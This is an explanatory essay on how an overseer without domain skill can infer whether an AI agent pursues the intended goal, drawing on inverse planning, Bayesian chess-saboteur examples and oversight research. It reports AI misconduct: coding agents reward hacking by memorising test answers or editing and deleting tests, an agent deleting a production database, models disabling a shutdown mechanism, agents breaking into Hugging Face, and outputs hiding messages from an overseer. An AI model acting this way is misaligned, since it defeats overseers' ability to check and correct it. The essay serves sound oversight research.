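# Telling which goal an agent pursues without being able to do its task

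## What does it mean to tell an agent's goal without sharing its skill?

Goal attribution means concluding from evidence that an agent pursues one goal and not another. For example, when a car drifts toward the exit lane, the driver behind concludes that it is leaving the motorway. That driver could make the same maneuver, but many observers watch work they could not do themselves. They know what result they want from the work and have to decide whether the agent is pursuing the same result.

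A manager at a parcel company cannot program. The company's software overcharges for some heavy parcels, and she has told a coding agent (a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on its own) to repair the fault. The software's programmers left five tests, each of which compares the software's charge for a sample parcel with the correct charge. Two tests failed in the morning, and in the afternoon the agent reports that all five pass. The manager can open the files it changed, but she can't understand them. Is the agent repairing the fault or only making the tests pass?

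Reward hacking is the usual name for getting a high score by exploiting how someone scores the work instead of doing what that person wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewarding coding agents, describes agents that write code to fit the sample inputs and expected answers in the tests they can see, and agents that alter the testing setup instead of fixing the faulty software. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks that range up to operating system kernels, documents agents that memorized the tests in lookup tables. At the parcel company, such a table would list five parcels with the right charge for each, and the sixth parcel could still get a wrong bill.

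An overseer is the person or model that must judge the agent and knows which outcome to want. The manager is an overseer, but she lacks domain skill, which is the ability to do the agent's task, or at least to rank the available actions by how well they serve a goal. A chess commentator who would lose to both players still has domain skill if he can see that one move is stronger than another. The manager can describe a correct bill in one sentence, but she could not say which of two edits to the software would bring it closer to producing one.

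An agent's goal is the outcome that its choices tend to bring about and that it would seek by other means if its first method were blocked. The second condition is needed because both goals in the parcel case can ordinarily end in the same report. Suppose the agent has been editing the tests and someone locks the test files. If its goal is passing tests, it will look for another way to make them pass, whereas if its goal is correct charges, it will turn to the software, where the fault is.

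How well an agent works is a separate question from which goal it pursues, so a manager who knows only that her agent is very capable knows little about what it is doing with that ability. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, found that capability and task alignment were only weakly linked across models. Task alignment here means following the instructions that belong to the task and ignoring stray ones. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent in the comparison but scored comparatively low on alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment stayed much closer to its capability. Most of the failures were mild as wrong goals go, because the agent obeyed a stray instruction as well as the real one.

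Overseers in her position are already common in AI, and many are not people. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step that agents took on 305 computer tasks, and a single task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. The time this takes pushes researchers toward LLM judges, large language models that assess the output or behavior of another system. A judge may be no more capable than the system it assesses. Wang and colleagues ran their early trials with a lightweight model because it was cheap and could handle many requests at once. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating alarming AI behavior, predicts that a weaker investigator could gather substantial evidence about a stronger agent, though not about a superintelligent one.

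### Four judgments about a single step

Such a judge works from a trajectory, which is a step-by-step record of an agent's actions, its observations and, where available, its written reasoning. In *OSWorld-Pro*, each step has a screenshot, the agent's reasoning, a plain description of the action and the command that carries it out. The average trajectory has 55 steps. Each task comes with a list of subgoals, milestones that someone can check separately. For each step, the annotators answered four questions in a fixed order.

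For each step, the annotators first marked which subgoal the agent was working toward, if any. They then judged whether the subgoal was achievable with the files and programs at hand if the agent went on acting sensibly. Next, they marked whether the step made observable progress, not counting mere attempts or repeated checks of something the agent had already confirmed. Last, they marked whether this was the step that first fully achieved the subgoal. For example, their guidelines describe adding a slide to a presentation. Clicking the "New Slide" button targets the subgoal of creating a slide at the end. The click counts as progress if it moves slide creation forward, and as completion only if the required slide now exists.

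In practice, the four answers differ considerably, as the parcel case shows. The annotators judged 84.7% of the targeted subgoals achievable, but only 59.8% of steps made progress and 10.6% completed anything. So on roughly a quarter of steps, the agent was working toward an achievable subgoal but got no closer to it.

| Step | Goal it serves | Achievable? | Does it help? | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
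| The agent corrects the rule for parcels above 20 kg | Correct charges | Yes | Yes | No, a second rule is also wrong |
| The agent rewrites a rule that was already right | Correct charges | Yes | No | No |
| The agent looks for a price list that nobody installed and the repair requires | Correct charges | No | No | No |
| The agent copies the five test parcels and their charges into a table | Passing the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

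The last row is the one that should worry the manager, even though it has the best record. Three of the four judgments depend on the goal. For example, the lookup table helps a great deal if the goal is passing tests and not at all if the goal is correct charges. An overseer who grades progress without first settling the goal has therefore assumed what it is, when that is the question she most needs to ask. To fill in the "Does it help?" column, she would also need enough domain skill to know that the rule in the second row was right all along. It is much less obvious that she needs domain skill to fill in the "Goal it serves" column.

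Even people with the skill can disagree about progress. Wang and colleagues describe an edit that adds a function to a program but also causes a bug, and a judge could defend either answer about whether that is progress. Their scheme takes its subgoals from the task as the user wrote it, so an annotator can say which part of the wanted work a step serves, or that it serves none, but a goal like "passing the tests by whatever means" would not be on the list. Tasks that required coding knowledge went to a technical pool of annotators, not to managers who cannot program.

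### Three explanations of a harmful action

Suppose the agent deletes one of the failing tests. The deletion could have any of three causes and would look the same in each case. The agent may have the wrong goal, and want a clean report more than a working program. It may have a false belief, for instance that the test is left over from an old price list and that the manager would want it removed. Or it may lack skill, and have meant to move the file but got the command wrong.

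*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, sorts more than 3,600 failed runs under headings close to these. Its alignment failures include pursuing the wrong objective, its logic failures include reasoning from wrong beliefs about how things work, and its tool-use failures include calling the right tool with the wrong settings. An agent that changes failing tests instead of fixing the code goes under alignment, in a category for agents that submit output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. Without that evidence, the same edit might belong under another heading.

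*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a more drastic example, in which an agent told to free up storage space deletes the company's production database. The paper classifies this as an action far broader than the agent's orders allowed if the agent was still trying to free up space, but as a change of objective if it was now trying to destroy data. The delete command is the same in both cases, so it can't show which goal the agent had.

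Some researchers use two categories instead of three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists misalignment and mistakes as separate areas of risk. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts these terms and calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. Mistakes then include failures from both false beliefs and lack of skill. It helps an overseer to distinguish the two, because better information corrects a false belief but doesn't help an agent that cannot do the work.

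The distinction between a false belief and a wrong goal is also not always clear. An agent may try to pass tests because it believes that is all the manager cares about. Its immediate goal is wrong, but its underlying goal of doing what she wants is intact. One way to find out is to tell the agent what she wants and see whether its behavior changes. The post describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems, which looked like self-preservation. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the behavior disappeared once the instructions ranked the two.

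Ordinary people draw these distinctions readily. In *Judging Mens Rea*, Malle and Nelson (2003) report experiments in which students read about a darts novice who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly. Most of them (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said that he had hit it intentionally. That rose to 55% when the story had him hit it twice in a row. In a second experiment, a man flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends go to a movie. The students said that he tried to get tails if he wanted tails and knew what it stood for. To say that he got tails intentionally, they also required that he have the knack of making coins land his way; 76% said it was intentional when he had the knack, and 3% when he didn't. So people do not mistake a lack of skill for a lack of the goal. But the stories told the students what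 the man wanted, knew and could do. The manager has to infer all of this from what the agent does, and Malle and Nelson say little about how accurately people can do that.

One action can fit many motives, or as the post puts it, "Behavior underdetermines motivation." The post lists ten alarming behaviors for which investigators found benign explanations. One resembles the parcel case. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at math in general, and it often just copied in the answers to the practice problems. When the experimenters made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped, and they attributed the behavior to poor judgment. The same behavior can have a different cause in another system. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of investigation, found that reward hacking is strategic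 in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

An agent's own words are limited evidence of its goal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses an agent's written reasoning to separate harm it planned from harm it caused by mistake, which works as long as the reasoning is candid. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, describes agents that gave nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The essay's author found it hard to tell whether the agents believed these excuses. Experts can also disagree about agents' goals in a famous case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang and colleagues present the incident as an attempt to find answer keys. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn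 how the scoring worked.

An agent's goal can determine which safeguards its overseers need. If an agent deletes the code that monitors it out of confusion, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and its overseers need stronger and more expensive measures.

### The intentional stance

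The usual account of goal attribution comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. The player could take the physical stance and work from the machine's physics, tracing every current through the circuits, but this is hopeless in practice. The player could take the design stance and work from its program, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for that, even for their designers. The remaining option, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the machine as an agent that has information and goals, and to ask what the most rational move would be. The predictions are the same whether or not the computer really has beliefs and desires, so the player can leave that question open.

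*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Goal attribution reverses this process by inferring from an action the goal that would make it sensible. Inverse planning is a formal version of this method.

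An observer has to infer an agent's beliefs and desires together, because almost any desire can explain any action if the observer is free to adjust the beliefs. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people first revise what they thought the agent knew or how much it cared about its various goals, and only then doubt its rationality. These revisions correspond to false belief, wrong goal and, more loosely, lack of skill. But the order is a habit, and an overseer who follows it will suspect an unskilled agent of ignorance or a strange motive.

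An observer interpreting a person or animal can start by assuming that it wants food and safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models offer no such starting point, because researchers disagree about what drives they have, if any. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be described at any level of detail. A mouse running toward cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger. The objection is fair, but the manager only needs to choose between two descriptions of her agent's goal that predict different bills for the sixth parcel. An observer still cannot distinguish between goals while they predict the same behavior, as "pass these five tests" and "pass whatever tests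 I can see" do until somebody adds another test.

Dennett also noted in 1971 that predicting a chess computer's moves from the intentional stance depends partly on the observer's own ability. A player's prediction can fail because the player is wrong about the computer's information or goals, or because the player is "not so good as the computer" at finding the best move. In an example from his later essay, the computer will not take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose its rook. A beginner can say that the machine is trying to win, but without seeing that line, the beginner cannot say whether a machine trying to win would leave the knight alone.

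## How does an observer infer a goal from actions?

Dennett described in words how to work back from an action to a goal. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe gave this method, known as inverse planning, a mathematical form that researchers still use.

The observer first lists the candidate goals and gives each one a prior probability, which is how likely that goal seemed before the agent did anything. For each candidate, the observer then asks how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

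P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer therefore computes the right-hand side for each candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent acts several times with the same goal, P(actions | goal) is the product of the probabilities of each action given that goal.

It is harder to say how probable an action is under a goal. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action, and then a single slip would rule out the goal it really had. Baker and colleagues assume instead that better actions are more probable:

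P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for the goal)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. An action's value is how good the resulting situation is for the goal, minus a penalty for taking the action. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the agent picks actions that serve its goal. The agent picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is large.

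### A chess adviser who may be a saboteur

Suppose a strong chess player, the observer, watches an adviser recommend moves to a beginner. The beginner has three possible moves, worth 2, 1 and 0 to him, and the observer knows these values. The adviser may be a helper, who prefers moves with high values, or a saboteur, for whom the values are reversed. The observer initially assigns a 10% probability to the adviser being a saboteur and sets β to 1.

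The values of exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the helper's probabilities, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A saboteur has the same probabilities in the opposite order.

| Recommended move | Value to the beginner | Probability from a helper | Probability from a saboteur | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
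| Best | 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Middle | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 1 | 10% |
| Worst | 0 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 7.4 | 45% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observed action is under one goal than under another, here sabotage rather than help. A 10% suspicion of sabotage means odds of 1 to 9. The worst move has a likelihood ratio of 7.4, so if the adviser recommends it, the odds rise to 0.82 to 1, or 45%, and the adviser is still slightly more likely to be a helper. Three independent recommendations of the worst move multiply the original odds by 7.4 three times, or by about 403, which raises the suspicion to about 98%. Recommending the middle move is not evidence for either goal, because both kinds of adviser recommend it equally often.

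This multiplication works only if the recommendations are independent. If the adviser recommends three bad moves because of a single misreading of the position, the observer has closer to one piece of evidence than three.

The result also depends on how good the observer thinks the adviser is. One recommendation of the worst move raises the suspicion to only 23% when β is 0.5, but to 86% when β is 2. The same bad move is therefore much more incriminating from a grandmaster than from a casual player, who might have missed something.

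The observer could add a third candidate, a bungler who wants to help but cannot play and picks moves at random. If the priors are 10% for the bungler, 10% for the saboteur and 80% for the competent helper, then after three recommendations of the worst move, the saboteur is at 87%, the bungler at 11% and the helper at 2%. The 98% in the simpler calculation therefore came partly from leaving out the bungler. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the candidates the observer has listed, so an observer who never thought of "pass the tests by whatever means" will not infer it. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, notes that inverse planners usually consider a finite set of goals or only simple ones.

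### Do people reason this way?

These formulas describe an ideal observer, and people might judge goals in a quicker way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's judgments with the formulas' predictions in simple mazes. They told 16 people that a moving dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, then stopped each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. The models penalized each step by its length, so a sensible alien would take the shortest path.

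In one set of mazes, a wall with a gap stood between the alien and the goals. Going around the wall was a good way to reach goal A, but the quickest way to goal B was through the gap. When the alien went around, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest steps suited both goals equally well. An alien heading for B would have used the gap. To favor A, people had to compare the alien's path with the quicker route to B that it did not take.

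Baker and colleagues tested several models that allow different kinds of goals. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal, so every detour counts as a mistake. In another, the alien can change its goal along the way, and in a third, it can have a subgoal, such as stopping at the market on the way home. They also tested a simple rule that ignores most of the path and takes the goal to be whatever the alien last moved toward.

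Whether a goal can change also matters for the chess adviser. Suppose the adviser recommends the best move twice and then the worst. If its goal is fixed, one of the good recommendations cancels out the bad one, and the probability that it is a saboteur ends at 1.5%. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) gives a formula for goals that can change. After each step, the agent keeps its goal with probability 1 − γ and otherwise switches to one of the other goals, each equally likely. With a 10% chance of switching between recommendations (γ = 0.1), the same three recommendations give a 49% probability that the adviser is now a saboteur.

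The 2009 paper reports two further experiments. In one, another 16 people saw the alien's whole path and then judged which goal it had at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips to the same goal, then predicted whether it would go there directly from a new starting place or pass through a particular spot on the way. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

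| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model with changing goals best matched people's judgments in the first two experiments, and the model with subgoals did in the third. In each experiment, the best-matching model also gave the aliens' paths the highest probability, so people may have adapted their idea of a goal to what they were seeing.

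An observer can always explain a path better with a more complicated goal, by adding a subgoal for every wiggle. Bayes' rule limits this by giving complicated goals lower priors, so they need stronger evidence. People likewise inferred a subgoal more readily when the alien went far out of its way or passed through the same spot from different starting points. Baker and colleagues had found the same pattern in their earlier paper, in which 16 people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese. When the mouse kept passing through the same unmarked point, the viewers became more confident with each run that it would do so again.

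The rule that uses only the latest movement matched people's judgments almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.97. Its large errors all came from mazes with a gap in the wall, so for most paths an observer could guess the goal without planning anything. These correlations don't show whether people's judgments were right.

### Helping and hindering

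An overseer usually wants to know whether an agent is working for someone or against them, which is closer to the chess example than to the mazes. Ullman, Baker and colleagues studied this question in *Help or Hinder* (2009), using two agents in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree. The large agent could push the small one around, and its goal might be to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it.

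Their model describes helping and hindering with a single formula:

large agent's reward = ρ × small agent's expected reward − cost of the large agent's action

If ρ is positive, the large agent gains when the small one does well, and if ρ is negative, it gains when the small one does badly. The size of ρ sets how much the large agent cares about the small one's results relative to its own effort. The helper and saboteur in the chess example correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, with no penalty for the effort of giving advice.

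Ullman and colleagues made 24 scenarios, cut each into four clips of increasing length and asked 20 adults what the large agent wanted. They compared the answers with two models, inverse planning and a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close it was to the small one. They fitted the cue weights to people's answers, which gave the cue model an advantage.

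| What the models had to match | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that it wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Judgments that it wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Judgments that it is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Judgments that it is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues were slightly better for predicting when people would say that the large agent wanted an object, probably because an agent that wants a flower generally moves toward it. But they were poor at telling help from hindrance, and often gave the two about equal probability even when people were sure which it was. Helping has no typical movement. The large agent could help by pushing the small one forward, moving a boulder or getting out of the way, and a push in another direction could hinder it. Helpful actions all improve the small agent's chances of reaching its goal, but an observer needs to know that goal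 and the possible routes to it to recognize them as helpful.

The cue model also did badly on new kinds of scenarios. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42. Inverse planning did not need refitting, because it calculated the value of each action from the layout of the maze.

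People and the inverse planning model sometimes disagreed early in a scenario. In one, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large one came up from below, pushed it one step closer and left for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent was about to reach the flower anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. By the end of the scenarios, the model's top answer matched people's in 23 of 24 cases.

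### Comparing plans with and without the observed actions

To use the choice rule directly, an observer needs a value for every action in every situation the agent might reach. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, published a method in 2010 that needs much less. For each candidate goal, an ordinary planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. If O stands for the observed actions, the rule is:

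P(O | goal) / P(not O | goal) = exp(−β × (cost with O − cost without O))

The observed actions are improbable under a goal if they make reaching it less efficient, and probable if avoiding them would be less efficient. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the priors as before.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an agent that walks across a grid toward one of six goals, A to F, without taking the shortest path to any of them. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step about 1.41. After six steps, the shortest trip to A that includes the observed steps has length 11.2, while the shortest that does not has length 8.1. The difference is 3.2 for A but only 0.8 for C. With β at 1, the observed steps are therefore about 7.5 times as probable for goal C as for goal A. By the eleventh step, the only likely goal left is E, which is the agent's actual goal.

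For the coding agent at the parcel company, an observer would compare the easiest repair that includes copying the five test charges into a table with the easiest one that does not. The table is extra work if the agent's goal is correct charges, but it saves the agent from having to find the fault if the goal is only to pass the tests.

The method requires solving two planning problems for each candidate goal, and it works even if the observer misses some actions. Ramírez and Geffner tested it in six domains by hiding an agent's goal and revealing 10% to 100% of its actions. In one domain, the agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates, although about six words typically tied for first when only 10% of the actions were visible.

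They also tried a faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds, which may not be the best. With 10% of the actions visible, its top-ranked words never included the true one. Even with every action visible, it missed the true word in 27% of the puzzles. It had the same information about the agent as the better planner, so it probably did worse because it was less able to work out how much effort each word would take to spell. Skill mattered less in a domain about a hacker attacking computer servers, where both planners' top-ranked goals always included the right one.

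### Where the values come from

More recent versions of inverse planning handle more complex situations but still require an estimate of how good each action is for each goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a model that infers an agent's beliefs along with its goal, so it can account for bad actions the agent took because it was misinformed. But the model's choice rule still uses the estimated cost of reaching the goal after each possible action.

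Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, replaced the dots in mazes with a simulated body that rearranges blocks. They showed 60 people an action and asked which of two structures the agent was building, or showed them the finished structure and asked how the agent had begun. Their computational model's answers correlated with people's at 0.88. The model measures the effort a plan takes by the energy of the body's movements, and it simulates gravity, so it can predict that removing one block will drop the blocks above it into place. A version without the gravity simulation matched people's judgments significantly less well.

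In all of these studies, the researchers gave the models the information needed to calculate the values. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they built into their models how much effort each step took the alien and where it would lead. They didn't tell the participants this, because they assumed the participants already knew it. That is reasonable for a maze, since almost anyone can see which of two paths is shorter. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to be nearly ideal both at finding their way around and at interpreting how others do so.

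Far fewer people can tell which of three chess moves is best. In the chess example, an observer strong enough to rank the moves supplied the values 2, 1 and 0, and every later number depended on them. Goal attribution depends on domain skill at this step. The beginner receiving the advice could write down the same candidate goals, priors and formulas, but would have no values to put into the formulas.

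## What does an observer lose by being unable to judge the moves?

The strong player who watched the chess adviser knew which of the three moves was best. Suppose a second observer has never played chess but knows everything else he knew, including the 10% chance that the adviser is a saboteur. When the adviser recommends moving a knight, she can't tell whether that is the best move, the middle one or the worst. To her, all three are equally likely, so the probability that a helper would recommend it is the average of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, or one third. The average for a saboteur is also one third, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her suspicion stays at 10% however many moves she sees.

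Most novices know a little more than that. Suppose a novice ranks the moves correctly 60% of the time and in exactly the reverse order otherwise. A saboteur recommends the move that looks worst to the novice with probability 0.6 × 0.665 + 0.4 × 0.090 = 0.435. A helper does so with probability 0.6 × 0.090 + 0.4 × 0.665 = 0.320. The likelihood ratio is about 1.36, compared with 7.4 for the skilled observer. Raising a suspicion from 10% to 90% requires multiplying the odds by 81. The skilled observer needs three recommendations that look worst to do this, and the novice needs 15.

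The agent's skill also matters. A clumsy helper, with a rationality parameter of 0.2, would recommend the worst move 27% of the time. A competent saboteur still does so 66.5% of the time, so even the skilled observer's ratio falls to about 2.5.

| Observer | Likelihood ratio of each apparently bad recommendation | Suspicion after three | Number needed to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 7.4 | 98% | 3 |
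| Skilled, but a helper would be clumsy | 2.5 | 63% | 5 |
| Right 60% of the time | 1.36 | 22% | 15 |
| Cannot rank the moves | 1 | 10% | No number is enough |

For the novice, a clumsy helper lowers the ratio only from 1.36 to 1.35. Because of his own errors, a good helper looks bad to him about as often as a clumsy one does, so he can hardly tell the two apart.

These counts assume that every recommendation looks bad. A real saboteur sometimes recommends a good move, and each recommendation that looks good cancels out one that looks bad. On average, the skilled observer needs about five recommendations from a saboteur to pass 90%, and the novice needs about 130. The novice's figure also assumes that his errors are independent. If he thinks that giving up a queen is always a blunder, he will misjudge every queen sacrifice in the same way, and seeing more of them won't help.

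The novice also has to know how unreliable his rankings are. If he trusted them completely, three recommendations in a row that looked bad to him would make him 98% sure of sabotage, when the evidence supports only 22%. An honest helper would give him such a run about 3% of the time.

### Opposite goals, same behavior

Even a skilled observer has to assume that β is positive, because chess knowledge can't establish its sign. The choice rule multiplies each action's value by β, so reversing the sign of β has the same effect as turning a helper's values into a saboteur's. An adviser who wants to help but has a β of −1, and so tends to pick whatever does most harm, recommends the same moves with the same probabilities as a saboteur with a β of 1.

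Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a goal into behavior, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behavior and any goal, some planner would produce that behavior from that goal, such as one that ignores the goal and always produces the behavior. And whenever a planner and a goal together explain what an agent does, the reversed planner and the opposite goal explain it equally well. For example, an agent that always takes the best action for a goal behaves the same as one that always takes the worst action for the opposite goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

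Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which goal the agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds almost nothing to the program, so the two opposite explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, such as that the agent wants nothing and just does what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible account of a person's goals is longer than these, because it has to specify which mistakes the person makes and how large they are. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though they can fail in a contrived one.

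Their poker example shows that ordinary people, not just a perfectly perverse planner, can act in a way that fits opposite goals. Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is sensible under either. Similarly, a chess adviser who thought his pupil was playing losing chess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, would recommend many of the saboteur's moves in good faith.

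What restores identification is an assumption about how the agent plans or what it is likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that an observer cannot learn them from behavior alone. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. The calculations for the chess adviser used three:

- β is positive, which rules out the perverse helper.
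- The observer has an estimate of β, which determines how incriminating a bad move is.
- The adviser has one of a short list of goals with known priors, which excludes goals such as "recommend whatever I recommend."

Researchers can also learn how an agent plans from tasks where they know its goal, then use that knowledge on tasks where they don't. This still assumes that the agent plans the same way in both.

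The first assumption is usually safe. Reliably picking the worst move takes nearly as much skill as picking the best, so an adviser is unlikely to do it by accident. The second assumption is much less safe for a new AI system whose abilities nobody has measured.

### Outputs that a smarter overseer cannot check

A more capable overseer can rank more moves, but in some tasks even an overseer smarter than the agent can't rank them. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an early entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives an example from cryptography. SHA-256 is a one-way function, so anyone can compute its output from an input, but recovering the input from the output is meant to be infeasible.

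Suppose the overseer wants a string of bits that is not the SHA-256 output of any short input beginning with 111. An honest agent can produce one by flipping a coin for each bit. A dishonest agent picks a short input beginning with 111, runs the function and hands over the result. Both strings look random and only the agent knows how it made the string, so the overseer can't tell them apart and has to reward both if it rewards either.

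The reverse task, producing a string that does come from such an input, is easier because an honest agent can reveal the input and the overseer can run the function to check. A reader's reply to the article points out that the agent in the easier task has a short proof that its work is good, while in the harder task the only short proof available shows that the work is bad, and an agent that has it would rather not share it. The article's more practical example is an agent that makes pictures of cats, some of which may contain hidden messages.

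Arbital considers letting the overseer see the agent's thinking as well as its output, but the overseer would then have to understand how the agent thinks. Chess is easier, since everything that determines a move's value is on the board. Software is probably somewhere in between, because a reviewer can read all the code, but an agent may be able to hide a fault much more easily than the reviewer can find it.

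### Is there a fact about the goal?

One response to these limits is to deny that there is an objective fact to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard reject objective measures of goal-directedness. They argue mainly against a definition under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it is optimizing for that goal.

In one of their counterexamples, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. A mouse that wanted cheese could do no better than wander, so the definition can't distinguish it from a mouse with no goal. In another, every path leads into a black hole, so even a mouse that moves at random is taking an optimal route to it. In both cases the likelihood ratio is 1 because none of the mouse's choices matter. If someone puts cheese in the first maze, a mouse that wants it should start to behave differently from one with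 no goal. The examples therefore show only that some mazes are uninformative.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is harder. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and one of them moves away from the cheese. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle, but Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

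They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. They did no better than chance and concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. This is evidence against one way of looking inside a network, but it is little evidence about behavior. Running each network on data from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

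Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every such measurement depends on a model the observer chose. For example, the probability that the chess adviser was a saboteur fell once the candidates included a bungler. But the observer's choice doesn't determine whether the model's predictions come true. If the adviser's pupil should usually win under one goal and usually lose under the other, anyone can check the scores. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in appropriate settings, which is all an overseer needs.

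### Reading the goal from a flawed plan

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) shows that an observer can infer an agent's goal with much less ability than inverse planning appears to require. In the standard form of inverse planning, the observer works out the best way to reach every candidate goal before watching the agent, which suggests that the observer must be able to do the task at least as well as the agent.

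They assume that the agent doesn't plan all the way to its goal either. It searches a limited number of possibilities, picks a promising partial plan, carries it out and plans again. Their program keeps several hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan for pursuing it. When the agent acts, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the action. It extends a partial plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected.

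In one test, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, which lie behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door on the way to the blue gem, without realizing it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the program still infers that the blue gem was the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method can't make this inference, because it assumes that the agent can always achieve its goal.

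Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with a standard method that uses the choice rule for individual actions. The table shows how often each one's top guess was right once the agent had taken three quarters of its steps.

| Task | Possible goals | Planning in stages | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% |
| Collecting gems | 3 | 74% | 33% |
| Stacking blocks into words | 5 | 91% | 56% |
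| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% |

The standard method did better than the new program only on the smallest task. On the gem and server tasks it did no better than guessing, because it couldn't finish computing its plans. The new program also worked on real people, even though nobody had specified how they planned. It identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% with the blocks. It did worst, at 43%, when the agent stacking the blocks used a very crude measure of its own progress. As with the clumsy helper, an observer learns less from an agent that plans badly.

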